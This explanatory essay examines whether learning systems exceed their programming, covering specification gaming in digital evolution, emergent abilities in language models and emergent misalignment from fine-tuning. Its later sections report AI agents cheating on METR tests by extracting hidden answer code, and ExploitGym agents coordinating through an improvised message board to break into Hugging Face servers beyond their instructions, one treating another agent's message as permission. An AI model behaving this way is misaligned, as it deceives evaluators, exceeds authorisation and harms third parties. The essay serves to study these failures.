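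Levin does not appear to have published a reply to Hall. At least two people have built versions of the experiment, but there are no independent measurements of the clustering that could help settle the matter. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025), an informal notebook, shows animations of distributed lists sorting themselves even when some swaps fail. Its mixed version attaches each rule to a place in the list rather than to a number, so the rules never move and could not cluster. The browser demonstration *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* mixes numbers that sort upwards with numbers that sort downwards, but gives no measurements. Zhang and colleagues also tried opposite directions, but in a separate experiment from their main one on clustering. Those lists got stuck between 38 and 74 per cent sorted.

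### Different rules move numbers at different rates

The researchers who reported the clustering suggested a simple explanation for it. Some rules move numbers into place faster than others, so the early arrivals are grouped together until slower numbers move in between them.

Six numbers are enough to show how this could work. Below, *s* marks a number that follows the selection rule and *b* marks one that follows the bubble rule. To keep the example short, the *s* numbers all move first.

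| Stage | List | Neighbours with the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4*b* 1*s* 6*b* 3*s* 2*b* 5*s* | 0 of 5 pairs |
| 1, 3 and 5 have each jumped to the first place they can take | 1*s* 3*s* 5*s* 4*b* 2*b* 6*b* | 4 of 5 pairs |
| 2 has moved left past 4 and 5 | 1*s* 3*s* 2*b* 5*s* 4*b* 6*b* | 2 of 5 pairs |
| 2 has passed 3, and 4 has passed 5 | 1*s* 2*b* 3*s* 4*b* 5*s* 6*b* | 0 of 5 pairs |

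The clusters form and break up even though no number's rule refers to the rules other numbers follow. Letting one group move first exaggerates the effect, because in the experiment all the numbers run at the same time. But the selection rule can still move a number across the whole list in one swap, while the bubble rule moves it only one place.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with the lists that had repeated values. The clusters lasted in the two mixtures that included the selection rule, which needs fewer swaps than the bubble and insertion rules. They did not last in the mixture of bubble and insertion, which need about the same number of swaps as each other. The researchers concluded that differences in efficiency could explain the clustering.

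This is weaker evidence than it seems, for a reason the paper does not discuss. The bubble and insertion rules swap neighbours only when one is strictly smaller than the other, so two equal numbers can never pass each other. When a mixture of these two rules finishes sorting, its ten fives are still in their original order relative to each other. Because the rules were assigned at random, the clustering had to return to the level expected by chance, whatever had caused it. The selection rule can move one five past another, so clusters can last in the other two mixtures. The experiment therefore does not distinguish the efficiency explanation from its rivals.

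The total number of swaps is also a poor guide to their timing. Under the insertion rule, a number can't move until everything to its left is in order, while under the bubble rule it can move at once. This might explain why bubble and insertion cluster slightly even though they need the same number of swaps.

A direct test would give every number the same rule but let half of them act only every second turn. If different rates cause the clustering, the fast and slow numbers should still form clusters. Another test would adjust two different rules until they moved numbers equally fast. If strong clustering remained, that would be evidence against the different-rates explanation and would make Levin's suggestion about predictable neighbours more plausible. Nobody appears to have published either test, so the different-rates explanation is still only a plausible inference.

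### What the clustering exceeded

The machine only executed its instructions when it produced the clustering, although the order of the moves could vary between runs. The rules contain no randomness, but each number runs as a separate thread, which is a part of a program that runs alongside others, and the operating system normally decides which thread goes next.

It did not violate the specification either. The specification required the lists to end up in ascending order, and they did. It did not cover where numbers with a particular rule should stand during the sort, just as the name sorter's specification did not cover running time.

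It is less clear whether the author intended the clustering, because that depends on which author one means. Whoever first wrote bubble sort wanted to put things in order, which has nothing to do with clustering. But Zhang and colleagues built their version to look for unplanned behaviour, and they found some, much as Samuel wanted better weights without knowing which ones he would get.

The answer is fairly clearly yes only by the test of foresight, since the authors did not predict the clustering and describe it as extremely hard to predict. It is less clear whether they could reasonably have predicted it. Anyone who notices that selection sort moves numbers much further than bubble sort might expect some temporary grouping, though not a peak of 0.72 at 42 per cent of the way through the sort. As far as anyone knows, finding that peak requires a simulation, which would make it weakly emergent.

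None of this shows that the lists have a goal of clustering. By the paper's definition, sorted order counts as a goal because the lists can reach it from many starting points, sometimes even with a frozen number. This is a modest claim, since a thermostat also has a goal in this sense, and people built in both goals. Clustering would be a goal too only if the lists restored it after a disturbance. The paper reports no such test, although it says that emergent behaviours can "aim for" a particular value, such as 0.69.

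For a finished list with repeated values, we can work out the result from the rules. Suppose somebody rearranges the ten fives so that the two rules alternate. This breaks up the clusters among the fives, but the list is still in ascending order, so none of the three rules allows a swap and the clusters never come back.

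## Has a learning system gone beyond its program when it finds a solution nobody wrote?

Zhang and colleagues wrote every rule that their sorting numbers followed. In a learning system, people write code that searches for a solution, and then they use whatever it finds. "The program" can therefore mean three different things:

- The **training code** (or search code) produces candidate solutions and keeps or adjusts the better ones.
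- The **objective** is the score that determines which candidates are better.
- The **product** is what the search ends up with, such as an evolved program or the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it responds to input.

People write the training code and the objective, but nobody writes the product, just as nobody wrote the weights that Samuel's checkers program found.

The three parts are easiest to see in digital evolution, which breeds programs or simulated creatures. The search code scores a population of candidates using a rule called a fitness function, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. For a walking robot, the fitness function might be the distance the robot covers before it falls over.

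*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such experiments that produced results the researchers had not expected. The stories were the best of 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often this happens, but the people who ran the experiments supplied the details.

### Three shortcuts

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. He wanted them to find ways of moving over land, perhaps with legs or by wriggling like a snake. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which also somersaulted to get further.

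This worked because the middle of a 20-metre tower is 10 metres up and lands about 10 metres to one side when the tower topples. Over ten seconds, that averages one metre per second, which is a walking pace, even though the tower can't walk. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to fall before the scoring began.

Another case involves GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Its user writes a set of tests, and candidates that pass more tests have more offspring. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes sorted incorrectly. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg found a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers in the wrong order. A better test would also check that every number in the input appeared in the output the same number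 of times.

In a separate repair experiment, researchers stored the output they wanted in text files and scored each candidate program by how close its output came to the stored one. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were obviously still broken. One of the candidates, not the repair system itself, had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The other candidates got full marks too, so deleting the files gave that candidate no advantage over them. The deletion was more like an accident that broke the scoring than a trick that evolution had gradually improved.

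These are examples of specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective in a way that defeats what its author wanted. Lehman and colleagues compare it to following the letter of a law while ignoring its spirit.

The deleted files fit this definition less well than the other two cases. The falling creatures did have a high average speed, and an empty list has nothing out of order, but the broken programs' output did not match the stored output. Those programs satisfied the objective only if "the objective" means the number that the scoring code calculates. That is probably the better reading, because the search responds only to that number.

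A solution that nobody expected isn't necessarily specification gaming. In another of the stories, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they searched for the fastest way to walk with each foot on the ground for a given share of the time. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground. The search found that it could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

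Lehman and colleagues count the elbow walk as a legitimate solution that went beyond what the researchers expected. The falling creatures also scored well in a way nobody had imagined, but a robot with damaged feet might actually need to walk on its elbows. Nobody could tell from the search code which of these results pleased the researchers.

### A criterion or a solution?

William Punch once worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a search algorithm that scored each arrangement with the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the model, but the algorithm then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the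 collaboration ended.

The reply from Punch's team expresses the sceptical view of such results. The search did exactly what its code required, and the physicists got the low energy they had asked for. Lehman and colleagues quote a similar rule, "you get what you select for", from biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory. On this view, the falling creatures stayed within Sims's instructions and show only that those instructions were wrong.

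The opposing view is that the author supplied a criterion, not a solution. In the 1990s professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even something as simple as a table. He wrote fitness functions that tested, among other things, whether a design had a flat top, stayed upright under a weight, and was light enough to carry. The search produced an ordinary four-legged table, one with a small, heavy base, and one with a weight inside a flat base. Somebody built one of these tables, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades. Bentley had specified that a table should stand up but not how, just as a teacher who writes an exam question and marks the answers hasn't written the answers.

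Both views can be true because they rely on different senses of "put in," the same two that Samuel and Wiener used. The four standards show more precisely where the three shortcuts went beyond what people had provided.

| Standard | Falling creatures | Empty list | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of the search | followed | followed | followed |
| Specification, if it is the score | met | met | met |
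| Specification, if it is the task in ordinary words | arguably met ("move quickly over the ground") | not met ("sort the numbers") | not met ("produce this output") |
| Author's intention | defeated | defeated | defeated |
| Author's foresight | exceeded | exceeded | exceeded |

The sceptic is right that the learning systems followed their code, and so did their products. The program that returned an empty list did exactly what its code specified, but no person had written that code. People can often read a program to find out what its programmer meant, but they could not do that here because it had no programmer.

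The specification is less straightforward because a fitness function is both part of the search's code and the nearest thing the product has to a specification. A sceptic who says that the system did what it was told may mean that the search followed its code or that the product did what the researchers had asked for. Only the first is true in the sorting example, since nobody asks for a sorting program that throws the numbers away.

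All three results surprised the researchers, but it is harder to say whether they could reasonably have predicted them. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. They also write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a score will encourage. The mistake that led to the empty list is now well documented, so anyone who scores a sorting program only on order has less excuse than the first people who did so.

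Expecting a loophole does not always help a designer predict it, however. Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then knew that creatures might score well without jumping, and he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. But the search found another loophole he had not foreseen, a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and turned upside down as it fell.

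### One model with three scores

Large language models get their weights from training, and in part of that training, the code often strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards. Specification gaming in this setting is usually called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the older example of a program that learned to collect the same targets over and over in a boat-racing game and never finished the race.

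When somebody tests a finished model, the search is over and the weights normally stay fixed. The model gets a task with instructions, and a scorer checks the result. If the model passes by using a loophole, the tester has to decide whether that counts as a success.

This decision made a large difference when METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to measure its 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long a person would need rather than how long the model runs.

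METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

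| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The same runs can suggest different time horizons depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, fails three, and cheats on four. Counting cheating as failure gives three successes in ten, which suggests a time horizon below 20 hours. Counting it as success gives seven in ten, which suggests one above 20 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gives three in six, which suggests a time horizon of exactly 20 hours.

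The lowest figure estimates what the model can do within the rules, while the highest estimates what it can get past the scorer. The lowest figure may be an underestimate, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is partly why the upper end of the interval is as high as 11,400 hours, or more than five years of 40-hour weeks.

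METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and test results OpenAI shared. The choice of method still affects how the model compares with its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

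METR's definition of cheating covers two kinds of behaviour that count differently under the four standards. If the model used a strategy the task disallowed, the run violated its specification, even if the scorer passed it. If the model exploited a bug that no instruction mentioned, the run was more like the empty list, and only the tester's intention clearly rules out the exploit. METR adds that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore get different time horizons for the same model because one wrote clearer instructions.

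### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task went to an agent, a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own. The agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and its instructions required it to use one particular weakness. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

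Neither kind of isolation worked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

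METR's August investigation suggests that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out a forbidden way to get the correct data, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. Many described the attack as out of scope in their written reasoning and joined in anyway, although others refused. These findings change the account given in early reports such as Fortune (2026), which wrote in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers and may not have considered this cheating.

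Three people did the work behind METR's account over six days at OpenAI. They had so many long records to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes. The broad outline is more reliable than the details because OpenAI's own published account agrees on the main points.

The agents were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never included. They had read about it in the published paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the scorer tested only whether the data was correct. The agents could have passed with the answers they already had, and OpenAI says this activity brought "no improvement on evaluation score". The attack is a strange case of specification gaming because the agents were trying to get round a specification that wasn't in use, whereas Sims's creatures got a better score by falling over.

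A sceptic therefore has to explain the agents' behaviour by their training, not just by what the test rewarded. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the test. If so, the training rewards produced a habit that continued in the test, where it was not rewarded. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from OpenAI alone, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

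The tasks probably contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many may have been impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared to have no solution.

### Exceeding permission and exceeding programming

Authorisation is permission from somebody who has the right to give it. It is easy to confuse with programming. People might say that the agents in the July attack did something they were not allowed to do, or that they did something they were not programmed to do, but one can be true without the other. If the club secretary ran the name sorter on a membership list she had no right to see, she would exceed her authorisation, but the program would do exactly what its author wrote it to do. The researchers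 did not foresee that their robot would walk on its elbows, but nobody had forbidden it to do that.

The attack clearly exceeded the agents' authorisation. OpenAI's instructions limited them to one approach, and Hugging Face had not agreed to let anybody break into its servers. If OpenAI had ordered the attack, the agents would have followed their specification and carried out OpenAI's intention, but they would still have lacked authorisation, because OpenAI cannot give anyone permission to enter another company's computers.

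Having access to something is also different from having permission to use it in a particular way. OpenAI had given agents access to a service for installing software packages. In May some of them used it to leave notes for each other, at first without breaking into anything. They were repurposing the service, because it stored the notes as it would any other files, but they were not authorised to use it that way.

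Agents could also be wrong about who could give permission. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, which the first agent treated as authorisation in its reasoning. The message was part of the input that determined what the first agent did next, but its sender had no authority to approve anything.

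Whether the agents exceeded their *programming* depends on whether the word means their code or their specification. Nothing in the reports suggests that the computers failed to run the models' code as written, so the agents did not exceed their code. They did exceed their specification, and more clearly than the evolved programs had. The tests for the sorting program did not check that the numbers stayed in the list, although the researchers wanted them to, whereas OpenAI's instructions for ExploitGym specified which weakness to use. If OpenAI also chose an objective badly, the mistake was probably in the rewards used for training rather than in the instructions for the test.

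OpenAI also did not intend the attack. Its technical report describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It is less clear how much OpenAI foresaw. It apparently did not predict an attack on another company, but one of its teams had seen an agent use the message board and gain forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. It could reasonably have predicted more trouble of this sort, if not the attack itself.

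OpenAI also writes that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true in the sense that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But people had chosen a test of how well models break into software, included tasks that may have had no solution, and run the models without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its customers. A sceptic can fairly cite these decisions to explain the agents' behaviour. The attack was still unauthorised, but that does not show that the agents did anything their code and weights cannot explain.

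The software around a model also affects how it behaves. After the incident, OpenAI measured how likely a model was to break into the systems around it during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this likelihood could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT. OpenAI was comparing one program under two conditions if "the program" means only the weights, but two different programs if it also includes the surrounding software and instructions. In the second case, the program OpenAI had used in July was much more likely to attack.

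## Do language models acquire unplanned abilities, or do users discover uses for them?

A language model has the same weights whether someone uses it to translate a letter or add up a bill. Only the prompt, the text the model gets as input, changes. Training might have produced the ability to translate without anyone planning it, or someone might just have found a new use for a program that continues text.

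During training, code gives the model part of a passage from a large collection of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The code then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses them to pick a probable next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

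### One set of weights, many prompts

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a simple case because it was trained only to predict text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it tasks with an instruction alone, with one worked example, or with several, usually 10 to 100. A translation prompt might contain "house: maison", "bread: pain" and then "cheese:", making "fromage" the most probable continuation. The examples did not change any of the model's 175 billion weights.

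| Task | Instruction only | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU, which scores similarity to a human translation out of 100) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

GPT-3 could also add, using the same weights. When the prompt included examples, it got all the two-digit additions right, 80.2 per cent of the three-digit ones and about 25 per cent of the four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so the model could not have copied most of its answers. Some of its mistakes came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

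The gzip example counted as repurposing because nothing inside the program had changed and its author would find the result ordinary. Nothing inside GPT-3 changed either, but addition was not a new purpose for it. Its developers wanted to know whether a larger model would make better use of examples, and they wrote the addition tests themselves. They had not listed every task that people might try, but they wanted a model that could take on whatever task a prompt described, much as the shopkeeper's order covers whichever supplier is cheapest.

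Other uses fall outside that general intention. Brown and colleagues mention phishing and fraudulent essays, and say that such misuse often involves repurposing a model. Someone who gets GPT-3 to write a phishing email has put the model to a new use without changing its weights, and the email may be ordinary prose.

This still does not explain where the abilities came from. Gzip's developers wrote the instructions that find repeated passages, so people who classify texts with gzip rely on a function its developers wrote. Nobody at OpenAI wrote instructions for translating French. The prompt could not have taught GPT-3 French either, because it contained at most a page or two of translated sentences, far too little to cover the vocabulary. GPT-3 must have learned the vocabulary from its training text, 7 per cent of which was in languages other than English. Training had therefore made GPT-3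 able to translate before any user discovered that it could.

The stray-symbol task is a less clear case. GPT-3 could hardly do it without an example, so the examples in the prompt may have taught it the rule, or they may only have shown which task the user wanted. Brown and colleagues do not know whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises ones it met in training, and they say the answer probably varies by task. They think it must have learned translation in training, but may well have learned to unscramble words from the prompt.

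### Abilities that appear in larger models

Brown and colleagues also gave the same tests to smaller versions of GPT-3. One with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit additions right. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many cases like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extending the trend from smaller models.

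Wei and colleagues call a language model's ability emergent if models below some size lack it, even if the ability is simple and easy to explain. Bedau's weak emergence is a different idea, because it depends on how one can derive the behaviour of a single system.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues, who built it, suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, later did better than guessing. Brown and colleagues had not foreseen that a larger model would be enough.

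Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. They start from the observation that a model's average error on each token tends to fall smoothly as the model gets larger. For illustration, they suppose that a model with *N* weights has a loss, or prediction error, of

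loss = (*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss falls as *N* rises. The probability of getting one token right is then *p* = e<sup>−loss</sup>, which also rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has *k* tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of getting credit is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following results.

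| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, accuracy per token rises by 0.15 and the average number of mistakes falls by 1.5. The share of fully correct answers barely changes at first, then rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Small models may also seem to lack an ability because the test is too short. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

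Schaeffer and colleagues accept that errors are not independent, but their predictions held up well. When they scored GPT-3 models by the number of wrong digits, the jumps in multiplication and addition became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

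### Are the jumps only in the scoring?

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual progress look sudden. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since the model gets credit only when it gives the correct option the highest probability.

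A smooth metric can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some jumps disappear. The score sums the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is right a quarter of the time, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth curve could therefore hide the point at which models begin to answer the questions.

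Later work found jumps that all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random seeds. On a test of adding numbers of unfamiliar length, their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary measures, changed abruptly together. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works inside.

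*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of an unplanned ability is stronger if the jump in performance persists across changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

This dispute is mostly about whether the abilities could have been predicted. If an ability grows smoothly, somebody with the right measurements could have predicted it, but it is still real. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers regardless of how anyone graphed its performance. And a sudden jump does not show that the ability went beyond the specification or the author's intention.

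The all-or-nothing metric is also the right one for some users. Somebody who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for one with nine correct digits. A model that gets the whole number right 11 per cent of the time is useless for this job, but at 60 per cent it might be worth using if there is a way to check the answer. A new *use* can therefore appear quite suddenly even though the model has only improved gradually.

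*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes an objection from Lu and colleagues that does not depend on metrics. They attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. On this view, a larger model gets better at a few general skills that users apply to dozens of tasks, rather than acquiring dozens of separate skills. This fits the tests of GPT-3 quite well, since adding examples often helped larger models more. But the general skills would still have come from training, so the objection reduces the number of unplanned abilities without eliminating them.

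### What should count as emergence?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that calling an ability emergent requires evidence of a new organisation inside the model that allows a simpler description of what it does. Neither surprise nor a sudden improvement is enough. Engineers, for example, can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows without following each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues call this replacement of many details with a few useful quantities coarse-graining.

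They list five conditions and expect at least some to hold wherever people use the word "emergence". The table applies the conditions to GPT-3's addition.

| Condition | What it requires | GPT-3's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More components of the same kind produce a new organisation with a simpler description | Larger models add better, but their scores do not show how they are organised |
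| Criticality | A rapid change produces a new organisation | Doubtful, since the curve is smooth when researchers count wrong digits |
| Compression | The system works better by using a compressed internal representation | The failures to carry suggest a procedure instead of a table of sums |
| Novel bases | The system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | The tests give no evidence |
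| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with different tasks | Weak, since accuracy falls steeply on longer numbers |

The last row needs some arithmetic, because longer sums offer more chances to go wrong. If each column of a sum is a separate step, 80.2 per cent accuracy on three-digit additions means about 93 per cent per column. At that rate, GPT-3 would have got about 75 per cent of four-digit additions and 69 per cent of five-digit ones right. It got about 25 per cent and 10 per cent. The comparison is rough, since GPT-3's tokens do not match the columns, but it suggests that GPT-3 had not learned one procedure that worked equally well at any length.

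Krakauer and colleagues see more promise in OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on legal moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity represented the state of the board, although the training data didn't include the board. That could be compression, because the state of the board summarises everything in the earlier moves that matters for the next one. But another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict moves.

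Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In a knowledge-out system, such as Langton's ant, simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. In a knowledge-in system, the complexity comes from outside, as when a model trains on a huge amount of human writing. The researchers would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it. A sudden improvement does not change this, because an ordinary program may also fail completely until somebody adds the last missing part.

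They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete. This is a fair judgement of the evidence they had in 2025, and it helps guard against calling every surprise emergent. But their conditions don't test whether a model exceeded its programming, since a model could meet all five and still do exactly what its makers wanted. They point out that engineered systems also have to hide irrelevant details, and that people rarely call these systems emergent, because somebody designed them that way.

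### When the weights do change

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case in which new training clearly changed a model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security weakness the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, although none of this was in the examples. They called this "emergent misalignment".

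*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment's two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so learning to write more code was not the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not have it either, which suggested that the apparent reason for the insecure code mattered as well as the code itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned a misaligned model on just 200 harmless examples, it no longer showed misalignment on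 their test.

The size of the effect varies a lot. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 26.8 per cent of cases after medical fine-tuning, 34.5 per cent after finance and 27.3 per cent after sports. *Position* (2026) found rates of only 5.88 and 4.52 per cent after fine-tuning on non-malicious data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. These figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different questions and scoring. But the lower rates are close to the 4.01 per cent that another group reported after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code, so malicious examples may not be necessary to produce the effect.

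Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what the model had learned before fine-tuning. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one that was active for toxic characters in text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this feature. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in other models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how it would answer particular questions afterward.

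If this explanation is right, GPT-4o had already learned to talk like a villain in its initial training, since villains are common in fiction, and fine-tuning made it do so without being asked. The change was unplanned, but it affected what the model tends to do more than what it can do.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to minor details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to fix a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradict themselves when researchers repeat a question, while leading models rarely do, so results from fine-tuned models like these may not apply to the models companies release.

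By the four standards, the fine-tuned GPT-4o followed its code and weights, and it met the narrow specification in its training examples, which was to write insecure code. Those examples contained nothing about Nazis or medicine. The broader behaviour went beyond what the experimenters had trained for and surprised specialists. It would be odd to call this repurposing, because a person could ask the original and fine-tuned models the same innocent question for the same reason and get very different answers.

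### Changing one thing at a time

One way to tell the two apart is to change the prompt and the weights separately. If a new result appears when only the prompt changes, the weights could already produce it, and a user may have discovered a use. If it appears when only the weights change, training made the difference.

Judging GPT-3 requires both halves of the test. With its weights fixed, adding examples to the prompt raised its score for translating French from 21.2 to 39.2. With the same kind of prompt, increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion weights raised its accuracy at two-digit addition from about 50 per cent to 100 per cent. The user selected the task and helped the model do it, but the ability to add depended on training a large enough model. The second half of the test also separates GPT-3 from Betley's experiment, where a change in the weights altered answers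 to questions unrelated to the training examples.

The test compares two results, so it cannot show by itself whether either was intended. The name sorter also gives different output for different lists, but nobody would say that every new list repurposes it. One still has to ask what the author wanted and whether they would have found the result ordinary.

Sometimes the result depends on the prompt and the weights together. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

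| Share of insecure code in fine-tuning | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

The user's prompt and the fine-tuning produced the misalignment together. Asking for the Python format is harmless in itself, but it brings out misalignment because of what the fine-tuning did. Somebody who tested only ordinary prompts would miss this and conclude that the fine-tuning had done no harm, while the first row alone might lead them to blame the format.

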